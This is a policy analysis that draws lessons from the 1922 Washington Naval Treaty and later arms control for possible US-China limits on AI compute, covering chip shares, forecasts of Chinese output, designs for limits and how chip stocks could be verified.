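Britain owed huge war debts to American lenders and faced severe labour unrest. In 1919 its government told the armed forces to budget on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. That year it also sent Admiral Jellicoe around the empire to assess naval needs, and he asked for far more than such budgets would allow. He wanted 12 new capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) and a Pacific fleet of 16, which would cost £14 million a year to run. The Admiralty's own projections showed that the United States could outbuild Britain in an all-out race.

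Japan's burden was heavier still. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) claims that Japan had been spending nearly half its national revenue on its navy, while the United States spent less than a tenth. The Japanese figure better fits the army and navy combined. In January 1921 an opposition politician, Hamaguchi, complained in parliament that 760 million of the 1,560 million yen in the coming budget, or 49 percent, would go on arms.

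The United States could afford its ships, but Congress was reluctant to pay for them. It wanted a balanced budget, and peace groups were pressing it to disarm.

### What the Washington treaty limited

On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by asking the naval powers to stop building capital ships, scrap ships he named, and hold their fleets to a fixed ratio. The proposal astonished the delegates. Five powers signed a treaty on 6 February 1922.

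| Total tonnage allowed | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

This put the first three navies in the ratio 5:5:3. Many accounts, including Costlow's, give the capital-ship totals as 500,000 and 300,000 tons, which are the round numbers in Hughes's original proposal.

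The treaty also limited individual ships. New capital ships could displace at most 35,000 tons and carry guns of up to 16 inches. Carriers could displace up to 27,000 tons, although according to the U.S. Navy's history of the treaty, each power could convert two unfinished capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. Cruisers could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, and each navy could build as many as it liked.

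In the official British text, published by the FCDO (1924), the signatories promised to "abandon their respective capital ship building programmes". The replacement rules, which HistoryCentral reproduces, barred them from starting new capital ships for ten years from the day of Hughes's speech, with a few named exceptions such as two British battleships. After that, they could replace a ship once it was 20 years old.

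Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025) puts the capital ships to be scrapped, including unfinished ones, at over 1.6 million tons. One of the unfinished ships was the American battleship Washington, launched five months before the treaty was signed. The US Navy sank it as a target in 1924.

The powers made political bargains alongside the limits. They agreed not to strengthen their fortifications on many Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines, which made it harder for an American fleet to operate near Japan. A separate treaty replaced Britain's alliance with Japan, and in another the powers promised to respect China's territory.

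### How far money explains the agreement

Lack of money best explains Japan's decision. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who had designed the eight-eight plan, led the Japanese delegation. When he heard of the American invitation, he said there was "no chance of building an eight-eight fleet" and that he wanted to drop the plan when he could, according to Costlow. Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister who became prime minister during the conference, welcomed the treaty because it would let him cut military spending, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

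Japan's navy wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, and Hughes offered 60. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. Katō consulted the senior officers in Tokyo, who replied that 70 percent was essential, but that a failed conference would start a building race in which Japan obviously could not match the United States. He accepted 60. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, he overruled his officers' protests by pointing to relations with the United States and the state of Japan's finances.

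Britain's prime minister, David Lloyd George, had similar reasons. He feared that a naval race would mean higher taxes or more borrowing and would slow Britain's recovery.

The American decision had little to do with whether the country could afford to build. The United States had the world's largest economy, and its ability to outbuild everyone else led the other powers to negotiate. President Harding said privately that the United States would race them if they refused to agree. Congress might well have refused to fund that race, but neither Japan nor Britain could count on that.

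Diplomacy and public opinion mattered too. In a foreword to the essays, the historian Ernest May writes that Hughes's proposal was so instantly popular that the admirals at the conference could not resist it. Histories written in the 1970s stressed how much domestic politics shaped each government's policy. Later negotiations, in which naval officers had more say, progressed more slowly.

American codebreakers under Herbert Yardley were also reading Japan's diplomatic cables. In late November they decoded instructions from Tokyo that allowed Katō to accept 60 percent if he had to, in return for limits on Pacific fortifications. Knowing this helped Hughes hold firm on the ratio. Japan wanted a treaty for other reasons, so the codebreaking affected the terms more than whether there was an agreement.

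Costlow concludes that arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made. This is largely true of the eight-eight fleet, but less convincing for ships already under construction. Lack of money gave the British and Japanese governments a reason to stop building, but each feared stopping alone, and the treaty let them stop together with the United States. Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, intended to resign rather than surrender naval supremacy to the United States. Without a treaty, Britain would probably have built at least some of its four new ships because the Americans were building theirs.

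### Cruisers, cheating and the end of the limits

Naval competition soon moved to the types of ship whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Japan led the world in heavy cruisers, which its navy treated as substitutes for the battleships it could not build. The naval historian Stephen Roskill, whom Costlow quotes, thought the conference had ensured that cruisers became much larger and better armed. Limits on battleships also encouraged work on aircraft carriers and submarines.

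A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to limit cruisers because Britain and the United States could not agree on how many of each type to allow. They agreed on limits in London in April 1930, in a treaty that allowed Japan about 60 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines. The treaty also extended the pause in capital-ship building through 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

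The Washington treaty provided for no inspectors. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains that the powers could do without them because warships looked different from merchant ships and were built differently. Intelligence services could watch a shipyard and see heavy armour and large guns going into a hull.

The signatories could count ships more easily than they could measure them. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty as both the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. The Japanese cruiser Atago was 20 percent heavier than announced. The American carriers Lexington and Saratoga displaced about 36,000 tons instead of 33,000, although the United States relied on a clause that allowed extra weight for protection. According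 to a historian the paper cites, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations.

The Yamato example is weaker than it looks because Japan began building the battleship in November 1937, after the limits had lapsed. The ship was nearly twice its announced weight, which shows how much a navy could hide about a ship, but building it did not break the treaty.

Japan's leaders became less willing to accept the ratio. On the day Japan agreed to 60 percent, the naval officer Katō Kanji had been seen in tears, shouting that war with America had begun. Hamaguchi, who had complained about the arms budget in 1921, was prime minister by 1930 and pushed the London treaty through over the navy's objections. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the following year. An AI treaty with unequal ratios could cause similar resentment.

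In 1931 the Japanese army seized Manchuria. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. In February 1936 army officers murdered Takahashi, who was finance minister again and still trying to restrain military spending. The treaty's limits lapsed at the end of that year.

Money was also scarce in the early 1930s, when the Depression cut world trade and with it the benefits that Japanese moderates had promised from cooperation with the West. Hard times had strengthened the case for limits in 1921, but now they helped the Japanese officers who wanted to take territory by force. The effect of scarcity depended on whether a government saw restraint or conquest as the way out of it.

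Costlow also blames the treaty for slow American and British rearmament. Congress hesitated to pay for new ships that the next agreement might scrap, and both countries built too slowly. In September 1941 a Japanese government paper argued for attacking soon because American naval strength would overtake Japan's within about a year. This argument is hard to reconcile with his claim that the treaty only ratified decisions already made. If Congress was unwilling to build anyway, the treaty can't be blamed much for the lack of ships. The treaty probably did make Congress less willing to build, so it changed behaviour, which helped in the 1920s but did harm in the 1930s.

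### Missile defences in 1972 and Soviet cuts from 1987 to 1991

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against long-range missiles, which neither could do well. Such defences were expensive and might not have worked. An attacker could overwhelm them by adding warheads, and documents published by the National Security Archive describe the expectation that more missiles on one side would create pressure for more defences on the other. The United States completed one permitted site, in North Dakota, and shut it down within months.

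The agreement on offensive missiles signed with it required even less. Downs and colleagues point out that it froze land-based launchers at existing levels when the United States had none under construction. The Soviet Union could finish those it was already building. Both sides could keep improving their missiles, and both fitted more warheads to each one, much as the navies had turned from battleships to cruisers.

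The 1972 agreements left much of the Soviet build-up of the 1970s legal, so the build-up is better evidence of what the agreements omitted than of cheating. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) instead treats it as proof that American restraint on defences achieved nothing. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build defences against smaller missile forces.

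The agreements of 1987 to 1991 went much further. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A 1990 treaty cut conventional forces in Europe. The START treaty of 1991 reduced the missiles and bombers it covered by about 30 percent and their warheads by 40 percent.

The Soviet economy was failing in these years, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to spend less on arms. His position resembled Japan's in 1921, but he also wanted better relations with the West, and the effect of economic weakness is hard to separate from that of his other aims. Costlow notes that the Reagan administration's approach to arms control changed little between 1983 and 1987, while the politics changed dramatically with Gorbachev's rise. An earlier Soviet leadership had also faced a weak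 economy but had not accepted such cuts.

The weaker side also had less say over the terms. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that START looked like a compromise between two ideas of nuclear stability but largely followed the American one. Scarcity that hits one rival harder may make agreement easier by making that rival give way.

### Whether easy treaties are worth having

Downs and colleagues argue that states so often keep their agreements because they choose treaties they expect to keep, much as a school orchestra that rehearses less can still avoid mistakes by choosing easier music. A good record of compliance may therefore show only that the treaties required little of them.

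They call the missing variable depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more each side gains by cheating, and the harsher the punishment needed to deter it. In their model, two countries each start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5 percent holds if each side would answer cheating with two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation supports a cut of only about 37 percent.

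The depth of a training limit is closely related to how much governments give up by signing it, so a shortage that leaves them less to give up also makes the treaty shallower. Anyone who argues that scarcity makes limits easy to accept therefore concedes much of what Downs and colleagues say: governments accept the limit easily because it requires less of them. If chips become plentiful again, the limit becomes deeper, and governments may then need enforcement that nobody thought necessary when they signed.

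A treaty's depth is difficult to estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The Washington treaty was deep compared with Japan's plan for 16 modern capital ships, since its limit of 315,000 tons allowed Japan only nine of the maximum size. But it may have been quite shallow compared with what Katō thought Japan could pay for. The choice of baseline is largely why Downs and colleagues can call the treaty ambitious while Costlow says it ratified existing decisions.

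A treaty that mostly writes down limits states already face may still prevent a later arms race. Between the signing in February 1922 and the end of 1936, Britain, the United States and Japan together started only two new capital ships, both British ships that the treaty allowed as exceptions. Budgets were tight in 1922, but the American economy then grew strongly for most of the decade. Congress could have paid for many more battleships, so the limit probably restrained the United States more in 1928 than when it was signed. The treaty also saved money, and its preamble, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), states the aim of reducing "the burdens of competition in armament".

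Easy agreements can also get rivals used to inspection. The naval treaties did little of this, but inspections under the INF Treaty gave American and Soviet officials practice before the more extensive inspections required by START. Technical work can start even earlier. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a group of scientific experts who spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Their methods later became part of the 1996 test-ban treaty. A ceiling on training that nobody was about to exceed could give rivals similar practice if it came with registers of chips and visits to data centres.

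Downs and colleagues warn against assuming that methods which work for easy agreements will also work for hard ones, but they do not object to shallow treaties as such. A government could reasonably sign a loose training limit to gain experience, as long as it did not treat good compliance as evidence that states would also comply with a strict one.

The strategist Colin Gray went further in *House of Cards* (1992). His "arms control paradox" is that the more motivated nations are to fight each other, the less interested they are in arms control. Bauer, in *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms*, summarises this as the claim that arms control is possible only when it is not needed. Dodge and Trachtenberg (2025) make similar arguments about today's rivals in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. Dodge adds that authoritarian states ignore agreements that become inconvenient, while the United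 States limits itself more than treaties require.

If Gray is right, a chip shortage matters little, because the United States and China would agree on a limit only after their rivalry had eased, when they would hardly need one.

The 1922 naval treaty is hard to reconcile with this theory. Costlow notes that while Japan was negotiating the limits, its official view of the United States changed from a "hypothetical" enemy to an "inevitable" one. Japan signed anyway because it expected to lose a shipbuilding race. Katō thought that holding the Americans to a fixed ratio served Japan better than letting them build at full strength. States that expect to fight each other eventually can still agree to avoid an arms race in the meantime. Gray could fairly reply that the limits had ended before the war they might have helped prevent.

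Another answer to Gray is that agreements can improve relations as well as depend on them, as the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* argues. The naval treaties are only weak evidence for this. Relations among the naval powers were calmer for most of the 1920s, but the treaty on China and the growth of trade also contributed, and the calm did not last.

### From warships to chips

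The naval treaties were workable largely because battleships took years to build, which gave rivals time to notice a new hull and start one of their own. The battleship Washington was still unfinished after more than two and a half years of construction when the 1922 treaty stopped work on it. Converting a merchant ship into a battleship would also have taken years, whereas a data centre can switch from serving customers to training without any visible change to the building.

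Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart, so an agreement would need intrusive inspections. But AI is spreading through so many military and commercial systems that inspectors could learn many secrets. Inspecting warships could also have revealed secrets, but warships were easy to tell from civilian ships, and the naval powers relied on their own intelligence gathering instead of inspections.

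Their prediction concerns AI systems used by armed forces, and a limit on training is somewhat easier to check. Daley points out that a cluster of thousands of chips is a physical installation with a large power supply and depends on a narrow supply chain. It is therefore visible in some of the ways that shipyards and warships are, but what the chips are doing is much harder to see. The same cluster may also serve commercial customers and intelligence agencies, so inspectors checking a training run could learn other secrets. Cheating is also a risk, since governments in the 1920s and 1930s could count each other's cruisers but still got their weights wrong.

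A building holiday would also work differently for chips. The treaty assumed a battleship would last 20 years, so a ten-year pause left the balance between fleets fairly stable. At recent growth rates, most AI compute is less than a year old. A pause in making chips would therefore depart much further from what countries were already doing, and a pause in training alone would let them keep accumulating chips they could use to break out of the agreement.

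Substitution may also be a bigger problem for compute limits than it was for naval limits. A heavy cruiser could not do everything a battleship could, but better algorithms could eventually deliver, under a FLOP ceiling, the capability the ceiling was meant to prevent. Negotiators in 1930 could respond to the cruiser race by limiting cruisers. Limiting algorithms would mean policing research, which is much harder to observe than shipbuilding.

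The naval powers also built their own warships, so they could stop production by agreeing among themselves. The United States and China could not stop production of advanced chips without help from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies would lose sales.

The savings would also go to different people. The governments that signed the 1922 treaty paid for the ships themselves, so they could spend the savings elsewhere almost at once. Private companies pay for most frontier training in the United States. A ceiling might save those companies money, but the American government would see little of it and might lose tax revenue if the industry grew more slowly. The desire to save public money, which persuaded Takahashi and Lloyd George, would be much weaker in Washington today unless the government began to pay for frontier training itself.

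## Whether limits agreed in a shortage would lock in the leader's advantage

The Washington Naval Treaty held Japan to 60 percent of the American tonnage in capital ships, and many Japanese naval officers resented this throughout the treaty's life. A freeze on AI compute in 2026 would hold China to about 14 percent of the American total. China would have little reason to accept that ratio if it expected to get a better one by waiting, and a shortage changes what each government can expect.

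### How the world's compute is divided

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, chips made in China are included in the shares of delivered compute used earlier, 72 percent for the United States and about 10 percent for China. These shares are based largely on customs records, because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The American share of new compute reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026). China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but its chips are weaker on average.

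Other estimates differ mostly because they count different things. In March 2026, IFP used a figure of roughly 75 percent for the American share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave the same American share and 15 percent for China, but its dataset covered only AI supercomputers. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China by the end of 2025. That ratio is only about three to one because the projection counts weak and strong chips equally.

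The lowest figure for China is in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by then, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median raises China's share to about 8 percent.

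If the customs shares hold across an installed base of 40 million H100-equivalents, the United States has 28.8 million, China has 4 million and everyone else has 7.2 million. That puts the American lead over China at 7.2 to 1, close to Dan Wang's estimate of roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

### Forecasts of Chinese chip output

China's share will fall unless it can make or import new chips about as fast as the rest of the world. Most forecasts of Chinese chip output focus on Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips.

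| Forecast | Year | Huawei's output of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, aggressive assumptions | 2025, 2026, 2027 | 5, 4 and 2 percent of Nvidia's |
| IFP | 2026 | 1 to 2 percent of American output |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 2026 | Under 4 percent of Nvidia's |
| Epoch AI, Chinese memory only | 2028 | About 1 percent of Nvidia's |
| Epoch AI, optimistic case | 2030 | 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's 2028 output |

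The first row comes from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025). The IFP estimate appears in Feith's 2026 Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream*. McGuire's aggressive case assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate he had found. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. But Nvidia's output has grown so much that Epoch AI still expects a large gap in 2026, with Huawei producing 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia 23 million.

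High-bandwidth memory is Huawei's main constraint. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million AI chips this year will contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory, while half will use a slower kind. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

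Some analysts expect China to do better. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts China one generation behind in high-bandwidth memory and says it could catch up in 2028. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* thought Huawei could make millions of chips, although it too expected memory to hold the company back. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that China's share of world AI compute, measured by electric power, will rise from about 11 percent to 15 percent by 2031.

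These forecasts are partly compatible, since China can also import chips, smuggle them or buy them from its other designers. But the optimistic forecasts hold only if China's memory makers expand very quickly or its access to foreign chips improves. That access got worse in November 2026, when, as Parekh noted, Washington and American AI companies acted against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones. On balance, the evidence favours a widening gap until at least 2028, with much more uncertainty after that.

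### Three kinds of limit on the same numbers

A limit can freeze each country's total compute, cap every training run at the same size, or cap both countries' total compute at the same level. The table applies each limit to the stocks above, assuming a cap of 10^27 FLOP per training run for the second and a cap at China's present total for the third.

| Limit | United States | China | Ratio of totals |
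|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze of totals | Keeps 28.8 million | Keeps 4 million | Stays at 7.2 to 1 |
| Ceiling of 10^27 FLOP per run | Could do about 100 such runs at once | Could do about 14 | Free to change |
| Equal totals of 4 million | Gives up 24.8 million | Keeps 4 million | Falls to 1 to 1 |

A freeze suits the leader if it cares about staying ahead. A ceiling on run size reduces both countries' largest runs to the same level, so the leader gives up more. If each country put a third of its chips into one 100-day run, the United States could reach about 3.4 × 10^28 FLOP and China 4.7 × 10^27. If every tenfold increase in compute is worth v, as before, the United States loses 1.5v under the ceiling and China loses 0.7v.

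The figure for China may be too high. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's flagship site has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. China's chips are also harder to train on. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's. China might therefore lose less than 0.7v under a ceiling, or nothing if it could not yet reach 10^27.

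Equal totals would be the most generous to China and the hardest for Washington to accept. American companies would have to scrap 86 percent of their chips or send them abroad. Near-equality would also give the United States less time to respond to cheating. A common ceiling at the present American level would avoid the cuts, but it would let China's total grow sevenfold while the American total could not grow at all.

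In a tight market, a freeze holds back the country whose compute stock is growing faster. If the American stock would otherwise grow 2.5 times in a year, the United States forgoes 43 million H100-equivalents, while China forgoes only about 1 million if it has to rely on roughly Huawei's present output. The freeze would then benefit the follower, because it would stop the gap from widening.

If chip supplies from Taiwan stopped, a freeze could hurt China more than the United States. China makes its own AI chips at SMIC, whose factories would keep working as long as China could maintain them. The United States would lose little from a freeze if it could not get new chips anyway, but China would have to shut down its remaining production. This is less certain because the United States could also expand the plants in Arizona.

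A shortage would affect a ceiling on each training run least, because both countries already have, on paper, enough chips to reach 10^27 FLOP. Any shortage would make equal compute totals harder for the United States to accept, because it could not quickly replace what it gave up if the agreement failed.

### Why expectations matter more than the present ratio

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when a deal would leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state growing stronger may promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. Robert Powell developed this argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that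 the rising state cannot offer enough today to make up for what its rival will lose later.

Neither wrote about AI, but the same reasoning applies to a freeze. A follower that expects to catch up would be signing away its future gains. A follower that expects to fall behind would want to sign at once. With gaps measured in doublings,

follower's gain from a freeze = log2(future ratio without a freeze) − log2(ratio when frozen)

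The table compares three possible futures with a freeze at 7.2 to 1.

| Without a freeze | Future ratio | China's gain from a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| China closes the gap: 15 percent of world compute by 2031, against 69 percent for the United States | 4.6 to 1 | −0.6 of a doubling |
| China falls behind: it adds 2 million H100-equivalents in two years while the American stock grows 2.5 times a year | 30 to 1 | +2.1 |
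| Supply stop: China adds 1 million a year for five years and the United States adds none | 3.2 to 1 | −1.2 |

The first row uses Europe 2031's shares and treats electric power as if it were computing power. This overstates China's share, because Chinese chips do less computing per watt. The second row leaves out imports, smuggling and other Chinese chipmakers, so it probably exaggerates the gap. The third ignores chip failures and takes its production rate from Epoch AI's 2028 forecast for Huawei, which assumes the company uses only Chinese memory. If Huawei reached the optimistic 12 to 18 million a year, China would match the current American stock in about two years.

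In a supply stop, a country's wider dependence on chips would matter as well as its ability to make AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the American economy. Beijing might want a deal to protect its car and electronics factories even while its position in AI compute was improving.

An agreement also requires each side to expect the other to keep complying. In the second future, China would welcome a freeze, but the lead the United States gave up by complying would grow every year, so China would have to worry that the United States would leave. In the first and third, the United States would worry that China would comply only until it had prepared enough factories to take the lead.

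Agreement is least likely if each government believes the forecast that favours it. If Washington expects the gap to widen and Beijing expects to close it, both will prefer waiting to a freeze. There are signs of this. McGuire thinks loosening export controls would throw away a growing American advantage. Beijing's refusal of most H200s suggests it is willing to wait for its own industry, although its motive is uncertain. McGuire read Beijing's refusal of the weaker H20 as almost certainly a tactic to get something better, and Feith thinks some in Beijing may be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

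A tight market might bring the forecasts closer together if Chinese companies kept failing to get memory and their models fell further behind. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the delay could reach nine months. A halt in supply would more likely push the forecasts further apart, because nobody knows how quickly either country could rebuild.

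### What China says about unequal limits

China has long objected to arms limits that would leave it behind. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests above ground in 1963, Beijing called the treaty a fraud meant to protect their monopoly. It exploded its first bomb the following year. The commitment problem predicts this kind of objection from a state that expects to catch up soon.

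China has declined to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia. Fu Cong, then its foreign ministry's arms control chief, said in July 2020 that China would gladly take part the next day if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen. In August 2025 the ministry's spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that expecting China to join was "neither reasonable nor realistic". The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that year that the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile and China 600, a ratio of about six to one, which is close to the present ratio between the two countries in AI compute.

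The nuclear comparison suggests that China would reject a freeze on total compute and might demand deep American cuts first. The comparison is less informative about a ceiling on each training run, which would apply equally to both countries. China has also been expanding its nuclear forces quickly, so it may have refused nuclear limits as much because of its plans as because of any principle of equality.

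The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made inequality permanent. It recognises as nuclear powers only the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967, and every other member promises never to acquire one. In return, the treaty offers access to civil nuclear technology and commits its members to pursue disarmament. Many states without nuclear weapons complain that the five have not kept their side of the bargain. China denounced the treaty as discriminatory for years before joining in 1992 as one of the five. India never joined, and its leaders objected to a world of nuclear haves and have-nots.

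Some 190 states have accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty even though it lets only a few of them keep nuclear weapons, so unequal limits can last. Many of them gained more from knowing that their neighbours would not get nuclear weapons than they lost by forgoing their own. But a limit on frontier training could not do much without China, whereas the treaty could succeed without India, Pakistan and Israel, the main states that stayed out.

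### What might make a limit acceptable to both

One remedy is a growth allowance, which would let the follower's total rise faster than the leader's. If the American stock stayed constant and China's grew 50 percent a year, China would have half as much compute as the United States after 3.2 years and an equal amount after 4.9 years. In a shortage, however, China might be unable to use the allowance, because growing that fast would take 2 million H100-equivalents in the first year, more than twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

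The closest published idea is an export policy proposed by Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026). In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, they argue that American rules should aim to keep total American compute ahead of China's, rather than keep each exported chip a generation behind. A treaty could use the same measure and let China's compute grow until the ratio of American to Chinese compute fell to an agreed floor, such as three to one.

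Washington would probably object that no compute allowance for China is safe. CSIS argues that China needs only enough compute in one place for a single laboratory to match the Americans, not parity in national totals. By that reasoning, a three-to-one lead in national totals could make the United States feel safer than it is. An allowance would be less risky for the United States if the agreement also capped the size of each training run, since China could then add chips but not use them for a run above the cap.

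Relief from export controls would supply the missing chips. McGuire estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own annual chip production could provide until 2028 or 2029. Given the stocks above, those chips would cut the American lead from 7.2 times China's compute to 4.1 times. If making them also displaced 1.7 times as much American compute as they gave China, as IFP calculates for a market with no spare memory, the lead would fall to about 3.4 times. The same relief is therefore a larger concession in a shortage than in a glut.

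If the leader gave China chips in exchange for agreeing to a limit, it also could not take them back if China later left the agreement. Delivering the chips monthly, and stopping if China broke the limit, would reduce this risk but not remove it. Selling China chipmaking equipment would do more for China's long-term position, but Feith thinks equipment may be the most important thing to control, because China could use it to make its own chips for years.

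Shared access to AI services would let China use the most capable models without owning the chips that run them. A treaty could guarantee Chinese hospitals, companies and scientists a set amount of use at a fixed price. The American objection is that Chinese developers could use this access for distillation, which means training their own models to imitate another model's answers. Feith calls this theft on a mass scale. An equal ceiling on each training run would weaken the objection a little, because China would have less to gain from copying a model no larger than its own. But serving Chinese users would also take scarce chips from American customers, and Beijing would have to trust Washington not to cut off access during a dispute.

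The remaining remedy is to limit the compute used in each training run but not total compute. This requires no transfer of chips, so a shortage does not make it more expensive. The leader's objection is that it would have to give up the larger runs its chips make possible, which might let China catch up in models. Dan Wang puts the American lead in models at only six to nine months, much less impressive than the lead in chips.

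Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is total compute, which he puts at nine times China's, and that the United States can accept limits on research as long as it keeps using AI widely. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left as China for everything else. If its total compute were only 7.2 times China's, it would have about 13 times as much left.

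Parrack's argument should reassure the United States more than China. With its extra compute, the United States could run many more AI workers in its economy and armed forces, even if both countries had equally capable models. China would gain equality in the size of training runs but could remain far behind in how much it could use the resulting models. It might still accept a ceiling on training runs if it expected to fall behind in both without one. If it expected to catch up in chips anyway, the ceiling would at least leave it free to do so, which a freeze would not.

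## Whether a fixed stock of AI chips would be easier to count and inspect

The United States and China would accept a limit on chips or training only if each could check that the other was complying. A supply stop would leave inspectors with no new chips to follow, but those are already the easiest to follow. It would help only a little with the much harder task of finding the chips that buyers already own.

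Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: finding the chips that already exist, tracking new ones from the factory to a monitored data centre, and checking that chips in monitored data centres do only permitted work. They think governments could track new chips today, because few companies control the supply chain. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first as limits get stricter, because breaking a stricter limit takes fewer chips, which fit in a smaller building. Barnett also considers tracking new production much easier than locating chips already sold.

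If the supply of new AI chips stopped, inspectors would no longer need to do the task they could already manage, but they would still have the one they are most likely to fail at. If chips were only scarce, inspectors would still have all three tasks.

### The accounts of a country's chips

Yoon et al. compare a registry of AI chips to the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium and plutonium, and think governments could set one up soon. The accounts for any country follow a simple identity:

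chips now = chips before + production + imports − exports − retirements

Retirements are chips that fail or that their owners scrap. In a supply stop, production is zero and imports and exports consist only of chips that somebody already owned, so inspectors have no new chips to lose track of. In a tight market, the world might still add 60 million H100-equivalents in a year. Losing track of 1 percent of those would mean missing 600,000, about twice what a 100-day training run of 10^27 FLOP needs.

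However, the identity only describes how a stock changes, so an error in the opening count carries into every later total. China's opening count would be especially uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures attribute 1.12 million H100-equivalents to China at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's range for smuggling gives a total of 1.4 to 2.7 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in indictments and investigative reporting, and the rest of the range is an estimate of what went undetected. Stopping chip production at the end of 2025 would not have reduced this uncertainty of 1.3 million.

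Retirements would also matter more, because they would be the largest change in the accounts. Public data are little help in estimating them, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips that manufacturers have delivered and gives no failure rate. If the rate is between the 5 and 15 percent assumed earlier, a country that starts with 4 million H100-equivalents should have between 3.4 and 3.8 million a year later. That difference of 400,000 is again more than a run of 10^27 FLOP requires. Inspectors could resolve the uncertainty by examining each failed chip and crossing its serial number off the register, but only if the agreement requires owners to keep failed chips.

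The remaining entries, imports and exports, would become harder to check because any existing owner could become a seller in a supply stop. Even new chips often reach their buyers through intermediaries. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a few big distributors and a diffuse network of small resellers around the world. Under American law, Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers are not responsible for what resellers do unless they know a reseller means to divert the chips. Foreign resellers are liable, but American officials may need a foreign government's help even to see their records.

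In a supply stop, anyone who wanted more chips would have to buy them from another owner, and prices would probably rise sharply. That would tempt owners to sell to buyers who did not want to register. The trade in banned chips gives some idea of how much such buyers might spend. Gizmodo, citing the Financial Times, reported that smugglers had brought about $1 billion worth of Nvidia's B200 chips into China in three months of 2025. But an export ban caused that trade, and in a worldwide shortage smugglers would have fewer chips to buy.

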